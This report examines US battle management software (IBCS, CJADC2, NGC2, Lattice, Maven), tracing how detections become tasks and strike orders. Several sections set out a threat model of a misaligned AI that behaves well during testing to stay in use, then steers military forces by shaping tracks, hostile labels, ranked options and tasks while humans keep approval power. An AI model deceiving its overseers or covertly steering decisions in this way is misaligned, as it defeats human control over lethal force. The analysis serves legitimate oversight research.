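# Battle management software as a single point of military leverage for AI

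## What is battle management software, and what is engagement authority?

Battle management software gathers reports from radars, drones, satellites and soldiers, merges them into a shared picture, and helps a headquarters decide which unit or weapon should deal with what. Armed forces have given computers parts of this job since the 1950s, mostly in air defence. The United States is now trying to extend this automation to whole forces on land, at sea and in the air, using AI models for some of the sorting and recommending. Engagement authority is the right to order an attack, which normally stays with a human commander or someone to whom that commander has delegated it.

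### From a radar return to an order

In air defence, for example, a distant radar might detect a cruise missile flying low towards an air base. The radar belongs to one unit and the launchers with the best shot belong to another, but both units are connected through the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), Northrop Grumman's network for linking air-defence equipment of different makes and ages. The software combines the radar's data with data from other radars, works out which launchers could reach the missile, and recommends one battery and one type of interceptor. An officer in a mobile shelter looks at a symbol on a map, checks the recommendation and approves it. The order goes out over the network, a launcher fires, and the crew waits to see whether the interceptor hit.

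The scene is invented, but IBCS can do each of these things. Army Recognition's *US Army Integrated Battle Command System test intercepts two cruise missiles* describes the software identifying available launchers, recommending an interceptor and sending the engagement order. The shelters hold eight to ten people, according to Naval Technology. The main attraction, according to *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)* from the think tank CSIS, is that a battery can fire using another unit's radar data. This sometimes lets it defend a larger area, and it makes two batteries less likely to waste interceptors on the same target.

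The radar is a sensor. The launcher with its missile is an effector, a word for anything that acts on a target, including jammers. The symbol on the map stands for a track, the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, its movement and (if anyone has established it) its identity. Software builds tracks from raw observations. IBCS combines data from several kinds of radar, which makes its tracks steadier and less prone to clutter. All the tracks together, with friendly forces marked, make up the common operating picture, the map that users of the network share. A data fabric is the software that lets many separate systems, such as radars, launchers and headquarters, publish, find and use one another's data. Tasking means assigning any job, not only a shot, to a unit or machine. A commander can task a drone to watch a road, a company to move, or a truck to bring fuel.

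Command and control (C2) covers the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. Battle management is one part of it. *Defense Command and Control*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the Pentagon's definition of battle management as managing activities in an operational environment based on commands, direction and guidance. In practice, this means continually deciding which sensor, unit or weapon deals with what, and when. For example, once a commander decides to defend an air base, choosing which battery to use is battle management.

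Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, explains that IBCS matches weapons to threats partly to save the most advanced interceptors for the hardest targets. Williams, technical director of the Army office that runs IBCS, also describes tests of a link from defence to attack. The network computes where an enemy missile came from as well as where it is going, and passes the launch site to offensive units, so one detection can lead to both an interception and an attack on the launch site.

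Air Force instructors teach battle management as 13 sub-functions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Brown, in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, describes a model that splits command and control into its elements so that developers can see which of them suit machines. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who helped create the model, expects machines to take on some decision-making roles and people to keep the decisions that require moral judgement. On this view, a military can delegate many small decisions to machines without ever delegating the decision to fire.

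### What engagement authority covers

In American doctrine, engagement authority rests with the joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in an operation and may delegate it to subordinates. It covers only the decision to engage a target. Air-defence doctrine separates it from two related powers. Identification authority is the right to label an unknown contact as friendly, hostile or something else. Commit authority is the right to make a unit prepare to engage, for instance by sending a fighter towards an intruder or having a battery track it. An officer with only commit authority still needs further permission before anyone fires. A force can therefore classify contacts, move and aim its weapons before it needs engagement authority.

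The joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), sets out six steps for targets in general. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* also uses the colloquial name for these steps, the "kill chain".

| Step in doctrine | What happens | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect something, and staff judge whether it could be a target | Find |
| Fix | More sensors turn to it; merged data give its identity, its precise location and an estimate of how long it will stay exposed | Identify |
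| Track | Sensors keep it in view, and staff decide which sensors to spend on it | Keep watch, prioritise |
| Target | Staff check it against the law and the commander's guidance, match weapons to it and recommend an option; someone with authority decides | Prioritise, assign, approve |
| Engage | The order goes to the chosen unit, which acts | Strike |
| Assess | Staff judge the result and may recommend another attack | Assess |

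Approval is one of seven outputs that *JP 3-60* lists for the fourth step. The others include location data in a format the weapon can use, an estimate of collateral damage, and a check that friendly forces are out of the way. The approver works from these outputs and from everything the first three steps supplied. If staff discard a detection during the find step, or put the object on a list of things not to strike, it never comes up for approval.

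The steps overlap and repeat, and a single aircraft with its own sensors and weapons can sometimes carry out all six. The time between approval and strike also varies widely. For planned air operations, the U.S. Air Force usually allows 72 to 96 hours to prepare an order that covers 24 hours of missions. The joint force commander approves the missions, and the air component commander then passes engagement authority to the crews who fly them. For an unplanned target, the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes. Naval Technology quoted a Northrop Grumman spokesperson as saying that IBCS has an almost semi-autonomous mode, in which it will "launch on its own, unless you deny it". In this mode the operator can veto a launch, but has less control than if each launch needed approval.

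Officials told GAO that a targeting team of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation. They believed advanced AI tools could raise this to 5,000, though that figure is a hope rather than a measurement. It would average one target every 17 seconds over 24 hours, so either many people would have to share the approvals or each decision would be very quick.

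### CJADC2 and the main American systems

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. "Joint" means more than one service, "all-domain" means land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and "combined" means with allies. CJADC2 is a concept for guiding investment in many systems, old and new, not a single system that anyone could buy or switch off. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal year 2025.

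The idea arose because the services had long bought weapons and sensors that did their own jobs well but exchanged data badly. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) gives the example of the F-22 and the F-35, advanced fighters that could not share information, partly because they had different communication systems. In operations centres, analysts read data off several displays and typed it into another system, a routine known as "swivel chair" analysis. The Pentagon outlined its goals for a remedy in 2019, under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), and set up a team to oversee the work in 2020. GAO illustrates the aim with an aircraft that spots a threat and automatically sends the data to a carrier strike group, whose human commander then orders ships to attack.

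The Pentagon added the extra C to JADC2 in 2023. *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials* (Demarest, 2023) quotes Margie Palmieri, then deputy head of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, who wanted the new name to signal that American forces always operate and fight alongside allies. The original ambition, to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", was also changing by then. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

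In October 2024 the Pentagon's CJADC2 team settled on 12 functions that systems under the concept should perform, most of which are not about firing. They include following targets over time, generating courses of action and selecting the best, monitoring whether forces achieve their objectives, and giving direction to allied forces. Another is managing authorities such as rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fight. These functions are requirements, not descriptions of working software, and GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress towards them. Still, they show roughly how much the Pentagon wants software to do around the decision to fire.

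Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the U.S. Army's programme to replace its battlefield command network. The Army's *NGC2* divides it into four layers: hardware, communications, data and applications. The data layer is NGC2's data fabric. Modern War Institute's *Our Network Can’t Be the First Obstacle in the Fight* describes a plan for every echelon from squad to corps to use this fabric to draw on the same data.

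Lattice, made by the defence company Anduril, is software that shares battlefield data and routes tasks to units and machines. NGC2's common data layer is built on it. According to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, Anduril leads the NGC2 work at the Army's 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin leads it at the 25th.

The Maven Smart System (MSS), built mainly by Palantir, is the Pentagon's platform for merging data and supporting targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to use AI to identify objects in drone video.

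### Where a misaligned AI would come in

Developers train an AI model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can end up pursuing something other than what they or its users intended. Such a model is called misaligned, which does not imply malice or consciousness. In a fairly mild case, a model trained to raise the number of targets a headquarters handles might learn to favour easy targets over important ones. The more serious worry is a capable model that has aims beyond its task and behaves well in testing because good behaviour keeps it in use.

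Suppose a model of that kind were part of the software in the air-base scene but had no power to approve a shot. It might still affect how radar returns became tracks, which tracks were labeled hostile, which battery appeared at the top of the list, and where the launchers had moved the day before. The officer could still refuse any shot, but would be choosing among options the model had helped draw up. The model might therefore be able to steer forces even though a human kept the power of approval. If the same software shaped these steps for much of an army, it would be a single point of leverage, meaning one component through which an actor could influence a large part of the force.

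It is unclear whether battle management software is a single point of military leverage for AI. An officer can radio another unit to ask what it sees, and a recommendation changes little if the staff reject it. Much depends on how many units rely on the same software and how often its users notice when it is wrong.

This report concerns an AI acting on its own goals. Intrusion and human misuse are separate dangers, although their effects could look much the same to operators in the shelter. A foreign intelligence service might break into the network and alter tracks or orders. A person with legitimate access, whether a junior operator or a head of government, might use the software illegally. In both cases the goal is a human's, and any AI involved is a tool.

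The distinction affects which defences help. Passwords and encryption keep out intruders, but a misaligned model would already have the access it was given to do its job. The two threats can overlap, since an intruder could tamper with a model's training so that it later worked against its users. Ordinary faults also complicate the distinction, because a badly calibrated model can skew recommendations in one direction for months without pursuing a goal. Once staff correct it, however, it will not look for another way to skew them, while a model with a goal might.

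## How does a sensor report become an order?

A sensor report becomes an order through a series of shared records. Software beside the sensor writes a record of the detected object, and other programs and staff officers add to it. A person or program then writes another record assigning a task to a unit or machine. An AI without engagement authority would mostly have to exert influence through these records, so it matters what they contain, who can write them and who reads them. Anduril publishes much of the design of its Lattice software for outside developers, and the Army has described a series of live artillery missions that ran on Lattice.

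### What each layer of NGC2 does

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes the four layers of NGC2. The application layer holds the programs users see, such as the common operating picture and tools for planning artillery fire or tracking supplies. These programs draw on the data layer, where the Army expects AI and other analytic services to help share information. The infrastructure layer supplies computers and storage, partly in the cloud and partly on machines that must keep working when the cloud is out of reach. The transport layer carries data between users over radios and satellite links.

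Older Army systems tied each job to its own machine. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of a press call, Major General Patrick Ellis of the 4th Infantry Division says each specialist in the cell that coordinates aircraft and artillery has "a tool, a box, that talks to another box". Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to turn the boxes into applications that run on any of the division's computers and read the same data. A mistake in one box could stay there until someone passed it on, whereas a mistake in the shared data can reach every application that reads the affected record. More people then have a chance to notice the mistake, but it is hard to say in general whether that outweighs the harm from its wider spread.

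In June 2026 the Army chose common software for the data layer. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry form a mesh that connects the battlefield to the cloud. A third company, Raft, supplies tools for translating data and registries that list the available data and services. Each computer on the mesh, called a node, might be in a vehicle, a command post or a soldier's hand. Sensors and applications publish data to the mesh, and applications that subscribe to that kind of data receive it. A radar's software can therefore publish its reports without a list of the headquarters that will use them.

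The mesh can also work when parts of it are disconnected. The 4th Infantry Division has tested NGC2 in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. In the fifth, the Army cut off satellite and commercial communications and one unit's link to higher headquarters. The division still completed an electronic-warfare targeting and fires sequence using data that units shared locally, according to Anduril's account in ASDNews (2026).

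Many organisations write the software that uses these layers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) counts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Soldiers also write their own. MilitaryLeak's *How Team Anduril and US Army Took Lattice Across the 4th Infantry* (2026) mentions eight plug-ins that the division developed. One soldier used AI coding tools to make Circle-X, a vehicle maintenance app that can enter data directly into the Army's logistics system. Breaking Defense's *Here’s how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* (2025) explains that a new support element inside the division looks after the data and application layers, while the communications staff run transport.

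### How Lattice records an object

Lattice represents each object as an entity, a record that many programs can read. Anduril's *Entities overview* compares an entity to a bag of components. Every entity needs an identifier, a marker for whether it is live, an expiry time and the name of the software that created it. Much of the rest can be missing, because a sensor often detects something before anyone knows what it is. Lattice has map icons for destroyers, birds and rocket launchers, but also for an "unknown vehicle" and a "possible person".

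Entities take three main forms. Assets are things under friendly control, such as drones and radars, and may accept jobs. Tracks are detected objects that friendly forces do not control, such as an aircraft on radar or a person on camera. Geo-entities are points or shapes on the map, such as an airfield or an operating zone for autonomous vehicles.

In Lattice, the disposition field marks an entity as friendly, neutral or something else, and it determines the frame and colour of the entity's symbol on the map. An officer who looks at a hostile symbol is therefore seeing a value that some person or program entered, which may be wrong.

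Most records are short-lived. Lattice deletes a record once its expiry time passes, so the source has to keep publishing it. In Anduril's examples, an aircraft track expires after five minutes, and a drone republishes its own record every five seconds. If a radar stops working, its tracks should therefore disappear fairly soon instead of staying on the map as if they were current. Developers can also create records that never expire, but Anduril recommends this only for long-lived information such as map features.

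Each entity belongs to the source that published it. Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, a reference for programmers, says that other sources, including people working at the map, may not edit or delete it. They can, however, override certain fields, such as disposition. Suppose a camera system publishes a lorry as neutral and an intelligence officer learns that it belongs to the enemy. The officer can change the label without altering the rest of the record, and can later remove the change. The override can include a note of where it came from. Because this is an interface for software, a program could make the same correction wherever the system's administrators allowed it.

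Anduril's *Building with Lattice* describes some of the programs that work on these records as data services, modules that enrich or modify data, usually without showing the user anything directly. Its examples include language translation, track correlation (working out whether two sensors have detected the same object) and using generative AI to synthesise a picture from many tracks. Correlation can stop a single tank from appearing on the map three times, but it also means that the officer usually sees a merged result and has to look for the separate reports behind it.

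### How Lattice assigns a job

A task is the record of a job. An older version of Anduril's documentation says a task "models a command to a networked actor". According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, every task has a description for people to read, a specification with the exact objective and parameters, and a version. It also records who created it and who last changed it. The author sends the task by naming an assignee. For a simple reconnaissance job, the description might be "look at the vehicle near the bridge", the specification would give the coordinates, and the assignee would be a particular drone.

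Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* defines the author of a task as a user or a system. In its worked examples, a software service creates one reconnaissance task and an operator's account creates another. The assignee may be "a service, asset, group, or human". In principle, then, a program can send a job to a machine with no person in between. A program can also send a job to a person, which is closer to what most people mean by an order.

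Anduril's *Listen for tasks* shows a human operator creating a task by choosing an asset on the screen, picking a job from a menu, selecting a target and pressing "Execute Task". The menu contains only the jobs in that asset's catalogue, which lists what it can do. Most of the public examples involve observation, such as visually identifying, monitoring, investigating or following an object. Anduril tells developers to work out the catalogue for their own use with a company representative, so the public documents do not show which jobs, if any, involve weapons.

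A component called Task Manager then routes the task to its assignee and keeps its latest status available across the common operating picture. In Anduril's sample run, the status goes from sent to received by the machine to executing. It ends as done successfully or done unsuccessfully, after which nobody can update the task. The documentation is inconsistent about the initial status, which is "created" on one page and "sent" on another. Operators can ask to cancel a task, which stops immediately if it has not yet been sent.

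The drone, program or person assigned to a task reports its status, so "done" means that the assignee has reported success. Confirming this requires another source, such as video of the area. This matters little for a routine reconnaissance flight, but more when one task depends on another, for example when a unit waits to move until a drone has finished checking a road.

All of this comes from documents for developers, who work in what Anduril's *Lattice Sandboxes* describes as an isolated environment with simulated data. Apps built there can move to other Lattice deployments, so the data model is probably a good guide to the real system. But the permissions in fielded systems are not public. The documents show that a software service can author a task, but not whether the 4th Infantry Division lets any service do so, or for which jobs. A task's required fields also don't include an approval.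 A deployment could put the approval into the specification or into the application that creates the task, and outsiders cannot tell which.

### How Maven turns a detection into a strike

The Maven Smart System brings many of the same steps into one interface. Its users include the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs the workflow from public demonstrations, interviews and documents from Palantir. The workflow begins with data feeds, and the command for the Middle East was using 179 of them in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. Human analysts are responsible for checking the labels.

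A user can then select a detected target and see which aircraft or other strike assets are nearby. The software compares these assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm can propose and rank them. After choosing one, the user can order the strike and watch the result on video in the same interface. Language models can help users query the data, but the basic workflow does not need them.

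Approval is the least clear part of this account. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user who compares the assets also orders the strike, with no separate approval step. American doctrine still requires a decision by someone with engagement authority. That person might be the user, or the user might get permission by voice or through another system that the demonstrations leave out. The public material does show that the person giving the order works from a list that software has assembled and may have ranked.

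Maven has removed a lot of manual work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famous targeting cell from the Iraq war. The corps needed roughly 20 people, while the older cell had used more than 2,000. CSIS also reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Much of the old work was drudgery, but it gave each person who copied a detection from one screen to another some chance of noticing that it looked wrong, and far fewer people are now in that position.

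### What happened in the Ivy Sting missions

Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025), a report on the 4th Infantry Division's artillery exercises, describes the steps a target normally goes through before a howitzer fires. The division's strike cell receives possible targets from an intelligence platform and vets them, largely by hand. It sends the targets it nominates to the Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell, which manages the airspace and chooses how to attack. If it chooses artillery, the Fire Control Element picks the unit with the best position and enough ammunition. That unit's Fire Direction Cell then takes the target data and directs the gun.

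Artillery units have long managed this process with AFATDS, a system that entered service in 1995. NGC2 replaces it with the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS). In a trial in May 2025, the U.S. Army passed a mission from a targeting system through AFATDS to AXS, which sent it to a rocket launcher for a dry run. Soldiers fired the first live shot on 15 September 2025 at Fort Carson, Colorado. *‘It’s about lethal formations’* (Heininger, 2025) reports that the software arrived on a Sunday night, and that soldiers trained on it the next day and fired with it that afternoon.

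That first exercise, Ivy Sting 1, was small. An observer on a hill sent a digital mission back to the division, and one gun fired one round. Over the whole exercise, soldiers fired 26 live missions with M777 howitzers, according to Soldier Systems' *How Anduril and the Army Are Rewriting Fire Missions with NGC2*, which appears to be Anduril's own account. In that account, Palantir's Target Workbench turned location data into targets and allocated resources to each, Lattice carried the data, and AXS handled fire control. Gun crews were digitally ready in under 30 seconds. Breaking Defense reports that soldiers preparing for the test spent more than two hours troubleshooting a problem with how the old system counts days.

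Such date problems are fairly common in artillery, according to Breaking Defense, so the delay was not simply bad luck. The test was still narrow. Officials described Ivy Sting 1 as a validation of the system, not a stress test. No other units were in the field, so the exercise did not test the choice of which battery should fire, one of the main decisions battle management software is supposed to help with.

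At Ivy Sting 2, about six weeks later, the division used three guns, several observers and a drone. ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), an Anduril release, describes how AI models from the company Striveworks searched the drone's video for T-72 tanks. When they found one, another Striveworks program designated it as hostile, and soldiers then reviewed the data and decided whether to strike. Ellis described this step more bluntly, saying "now it identifies that as a tank, which generates the fire mission". Asked whether humans still saw the target before anyone fired, Ellis said they did, and added that it was early days.

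The tanks were old vehicles on the firing range. The division had spent the previous week training the models to recognise them and already knew roughly where the target was. Ellis said the software made the process faster but had no figure for how much. Still, the exercise shows that in at least one live-fire setup, software labelled the target hostile and started the mission, and people then decided whether to go ahead.

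Later exercises added other services and more choices. During Ivy Sting 4, in early 2026, an Army howitzer used Marine Corps data to fire at a target the Marines had supplied, and the division sent its own fires data back to Marine systems. Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026) also describes an airspace tool the division made, which shows the flight paths of all friendly aircraft in one picture so that staff can recommend when and where it is safe to shoot.

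In Ivy Sting 5, a special operations unit found a target and passed it to the Army. Lattice generated several possible responses, and a commander picked one. The target data then went to a Marine rocket artillery unit without anyone retyping it. Anduril reports that this cut the time from hours to minutes but gives no exact figures.

By May 2026 the whole division was using the system in an exercise called Ivy Mass. Bailey and Walker (2026), in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, quote Sergeant First Class Nicholas Kindel on how a mission began. A forward observer entered data on a handheld device, and the system's algorithms determined what to publish to the artillery's map and to AXS. A fire support officer then sent the mission to the guns and could follow it to the end. The 25th Infantry Division also ran a digital mission from forward observer to gun line, according to the U.S.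 Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*.

### From a radar track to an artillery mission

Suppose an enemy howitzer shells a brigade of the 4th Infantry Division, and the division fires back. The mission below is invented, because the public accounts of Ivy Sting do not describe a live shot that began with a radar track. It combines steps from different exercises with Lattice's published data model and the normal artillery chain.

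| Step | Data written | Software that reads it | Where a person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects a shell in flight | A track for the shell and a point of origin on the map | Common operating picture; fires, intelligence and air-defence applications | The crew runs the radar; software shares its data automatically |
| A drone goes to look | A task with the drone as assignee, then status updates | Task Manager and the drone's software | An officer picks the drone and the place |
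| The drone films a vehicle | Video, a vehicle type and a hostile label | Target recognition software, then fires applications | Soldiers check the video and the label |
| The vehicle becomes a target | A target record with its location | Target Workbench | The strike cell vets the target and can reject it |
| Staff choose how to attack | Possible responses, then the chosen one | Software for generating options; airspace tool | Staff clear the airspace; someone with engagement authority approves the attack |
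| Staff choose a battery | A fire mission for one unit | AXS | The Fire Control Element picks the battery |
| The gun fires | Firing instructions, then status updates | AXS at the Fire Direction Cell and the gun | Staff direct the gun; the crew loads and fires |
| Staff check the result | Images from before and after the strike | Target recognition software | Staff decide whether to fire again |

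The first step resembles one Anduril describes from Ivy Sting 2, in which a rugged computer beside an AN/TPQ-53 radar translated the raw data into NGC2's format and shared it immediately, instead of passing it through several older systems as before. This radar tracks shells, rockets and mortar rounds and calculates where they came from. The first record of the enemy howitzer is therefore a calculated position, and the crew may already have driven the gun away. Sending a drone to check is sensible, but it delays the shot.

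The drone's task is the step with the least evidence, because the accounts of Ivy Sting 2 describe what the drone filmed but not how it got its instructions. An officer might have used the Lattice menu or told the drone's operator where to fly. Under the published data model, a software service could also have created the task, for example by automatically sending the nearest free drone to every new point of origin. A commander might well want this, since sending a drone to look doesn't require anyone to approve a strike, but software would then determine what the division looked at first.

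The person with engagement authority decides only at the fifth step, relying on the radar's calculation, the hostile label, the strike cell's vetting and a set of options that software may have generated. People can check most of these by watching the video, calling the observer or asking why an option is missing. How much they check probably depends on how many other targets are waiting.

The choice of battery affects the division's own soldiers, though it does not normally change who gets attacked. Officials at Ivy Sting 1 said the war in Ukraine has shown that forces have to move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire. The choice therefore determines which crew takes that risk, and also which unit has fewer shells left.

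It is unclear from public accounts whether the fire mission travels as a Lattice task or as a message in AXS's own format. If it is a Lattice task, Task Manager would record its author, assignee and status, as it does for a reconnaissance flight. If it is in AXS's format, those records would be in AXS, and the Army and its contractors have published much less about how AXS works internally.

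## Is there one network or many?

American forces still use many separate networks and will for years. But the same few software products are spreading through those networks, mainly the Maven Smart System and Lattice, the latter as the base of NGC2's data layer. An AI inside one of these products could influence several networks that never exchange messages.

### Separate programmes and separate networks

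In April 2025 GAO found that the services and commands were pursuing their command-and-control projects largely in isolation. It listed eight combatant commands that each had their own system or project for combining data. For example, Indo-Pacific Command had the Joint Fires Network, which gives headquarters a shared picture of targets, and Transportation Command had a logistics dashboard. The Air Force, Army, Navy and Missile Defense Agency also had their own programmes. Several commands could not explain how their work contributed to CJADC2. Air Force officials told GAO that the Pentagon's CJADC2 documents had not changed how they thought about command and control.

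Some of this separation comes from poor coordination, but some of it is deliberate. Command-and-control data often shows where friendly forces are, so the Pentagon keeps it on networks restricted by level of secrecy. Moving it between levels is slow, and the people GAO interviewed did not know of anyone working on the problem. Contractors' proprietary interfaces also make data harder to share. GAO estimated that full command of a contested battle using all the available data would require linking hundreds of critical systems. Officials in the Pentagon's digital and AI office said there would be no single data repository or integration layer for the whole department.

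GAO did this work between December 2022 and April 2025, before most of the growth in Maven and before the Army chose a common data layer. Even then, officials from several organisations worried that the Pentagon would become unable to switch suppliers without great cost, because the digital and AI office was using one contractor's AI software in its experiments.

The Army does not yet have a single network of its own. Three divisions and part of a fourth received an interim package called C2 Fix, which has its own commercial software for the common operating picture. NGC2 is supposed to replace C2 Fix. In August 2026 GAO reported that the Army tentatively aimed to field all four layers of NGC2 to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. The Army had no detailed schedule of which units would get NGC2 in which year after 2027, and no estimate of the system's lifetime cost.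 The Pentagon agreed to produce both.

The goal looks ambitious. The Army estimates that equipping the 4th Infantry Division cost more than $1 billion, and officials were budgeting for about two divisions or corps a year. At that pace, the Army would equip 12 more from fiscal 2027 through 2032, bringing the total to 13 of the planned 15. This is a rough calculation, since an armoured division costs more than an airborne one and the Army could speed up or run short of money. Either way, a large part of the Army will probably use older systems into the 2030s.

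Sharing with allies is even more fragmented. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) found that the United States still exchanged classified information with its partners through multiple bilateral networks. CJADC2's stated aim is to let every approved partner see and act on data from every other partner's command system. The Air Force was developing a common replacement, the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), but had not defined what its first usable release had to do.

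SABRE would protect each piece of data according to its tags, instead of relying mainly on the boundary of a network. A tag might allow only Britain and Australia to open a file. The Pentagon had no standard for these tags on its networks with allies, although it had agreed to write one. Some obstacles are political and would remain even with perfect software. In GAO's example, Australia and Japan might each have an agreement to share data with the United States, but if they have no agreement with each other, the Pentagon cannot put them in the same data-sharing environment.

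### What soldiers found at Capstone 6

The largest test of NGC2 so far was Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* reports that it involved about 10,000 participants, more than 90 technologies, and forces from Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. The 4th Infantry Division fought the training centre's resident opposing force across the Mojave Desert.

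The shared map worked fairly well. In Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026), Major General Ellis says that "what really worked was the common visualization" of where American soldiers were and where the division thought the enemy was. In DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), soldiers at lower levels said they liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, but they also reported overheated hardware, fairly frequent connection problems, and applications that did not show all the data they needed.

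Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, according to Axios. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. A whiteboard is slow and soon out of date, but it gives a unit a record that software cannot change. A map copied from the tablet will repeat the tablet's mistakes, but one drawn from radio reports might expose them.

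The drones were a clearer gap. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reports that no soldier it interviewed said the new drones were on the network. Some said they weren't, and others didn't know. Anduril said that one of the drones, its Bolt-M, was connected. Both accounts could be right, for example if the connection existed but the scouts had no reason to notice it.

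The scouts used these drones to find vehicles and sometimes to destroy them. They identified targets from the video on their own screens and decided which were worth striking. If the drones were off the network, an AI in NGC2 could not have sent them anywhere directly, but it could still have influenced the scouts through the orders and enemy positions that reached their unit.

All of this comes from interviews, reporters' visits and officials who want the programme to succeed. The Army's test command collected network data and soldiers' comments but had not released its results by mid-August. The exercise was also a hard test for new equipment, because the division banned contractors from the training area and some operators had very little practice.

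The Army may drop some of the weaker hardware and duplicate applications. Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying its command-and-control systems, told DefenseScoop that the data and application layers were easier to provide at higher headquarters than the radios and rugged computers that smaller units need. If so, corps and division staffs will share software well before the companies below them can connect to it reliably. An AI in that software would then influence plans, priorities and the allocation of units before it influenced individual vehicles and drones.

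### How the common software is spreading

In June 2026, the U.S. Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, ending nearly a year in which Anduril and Lockheed Martin had tested separate versions of NGC2. Lockheed Martin keeps its role at the 25th Infantry Division, the Army announced, but must now use the common components. Williams (2026), in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*, reports that the Army wanted to sync the two divisions by the end of 2026.

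More headquarters are adopting NGC2. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the corps at Fort Hood, Texas, as the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a new process that delivers the equipment together. In October Anduril announced a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion, though the Army could spend much less. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army has started with a base period worth $162.8 million, mainly to extend the data layer to I Corps. That corps commands four divisions across the Pacific.

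Anduril itself says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command-and-control software. The application layer has many suppliers. In October, the Army awarded contracts worth $93.6 million to nine companies for NGC2 applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Competition among applications makes it easier to replace a bad one, but it helps less with the common layer underneath them.

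Spending is a poor guide to which layer has the most influence. In the fiscal 2026 budget, the Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2. According to GAO, $1.7 billion of that was for the transport layer and $1.2 billion for infrastructure, together nearly 90% of the total. The data layer accounted for $140 million, or about 4%, although every application is supposed to use it.

Maven has spread faster than NGC2, probably because it is mostly software for staff who already have computers and a network. It reportedly had just over 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war in Iran increased demand. The American armed forces have about two million people in uniform, counting reserves, so 100,000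 users would be roughly 5% of them. But Maven's users work disproportionately in headquarters and intelligence, where one person's work can affect thousands of others.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is formally approved and has its own place in the budget, which makes it more likely to last. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together. Feinberg's memo describes AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of the CJADC2 strategy. The emphasis was different a year earlier, when officials stressed to GAO that many separate systems would continue. The two positions are compatible if Maven connects to those systems without replacing them, but *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything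 app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has already replaced several older systems.

The Army is also teaching Maven in its schools. According to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, Maven automates work that staff used to do in older programs such as the Command Post Computing Environment. Officers who learn only Maven may struggle to use those programs if Maven fails, even where the Army has kept them running.

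Access to Maven has widened in the Marine Corps, for example. In 2025 the Corps allowed only certain commands to use Maven, and only through the military's secret-level network. Since 1 October 2026, Terrill reports, a new licence has let every command, including the reserves, open accounts on any network where its people have authorised access. Actual use is lower than this suggests. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in one month last summer. The Marines have also moved their regular situation reports into a Maven application, so the software now handles reporting up the chain of command as well as targeting data.

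The Marine licence also shows how separate networks can use the same software. The secret-level network and the less restricted ones remain separate, so a Marine on one may be unable to send a file to a Marine on another, but both may be using Maven. Public documents do not show how much code Maven shares with Palantir's part of NGC2's data layer, or how closely the Army will connect the two.

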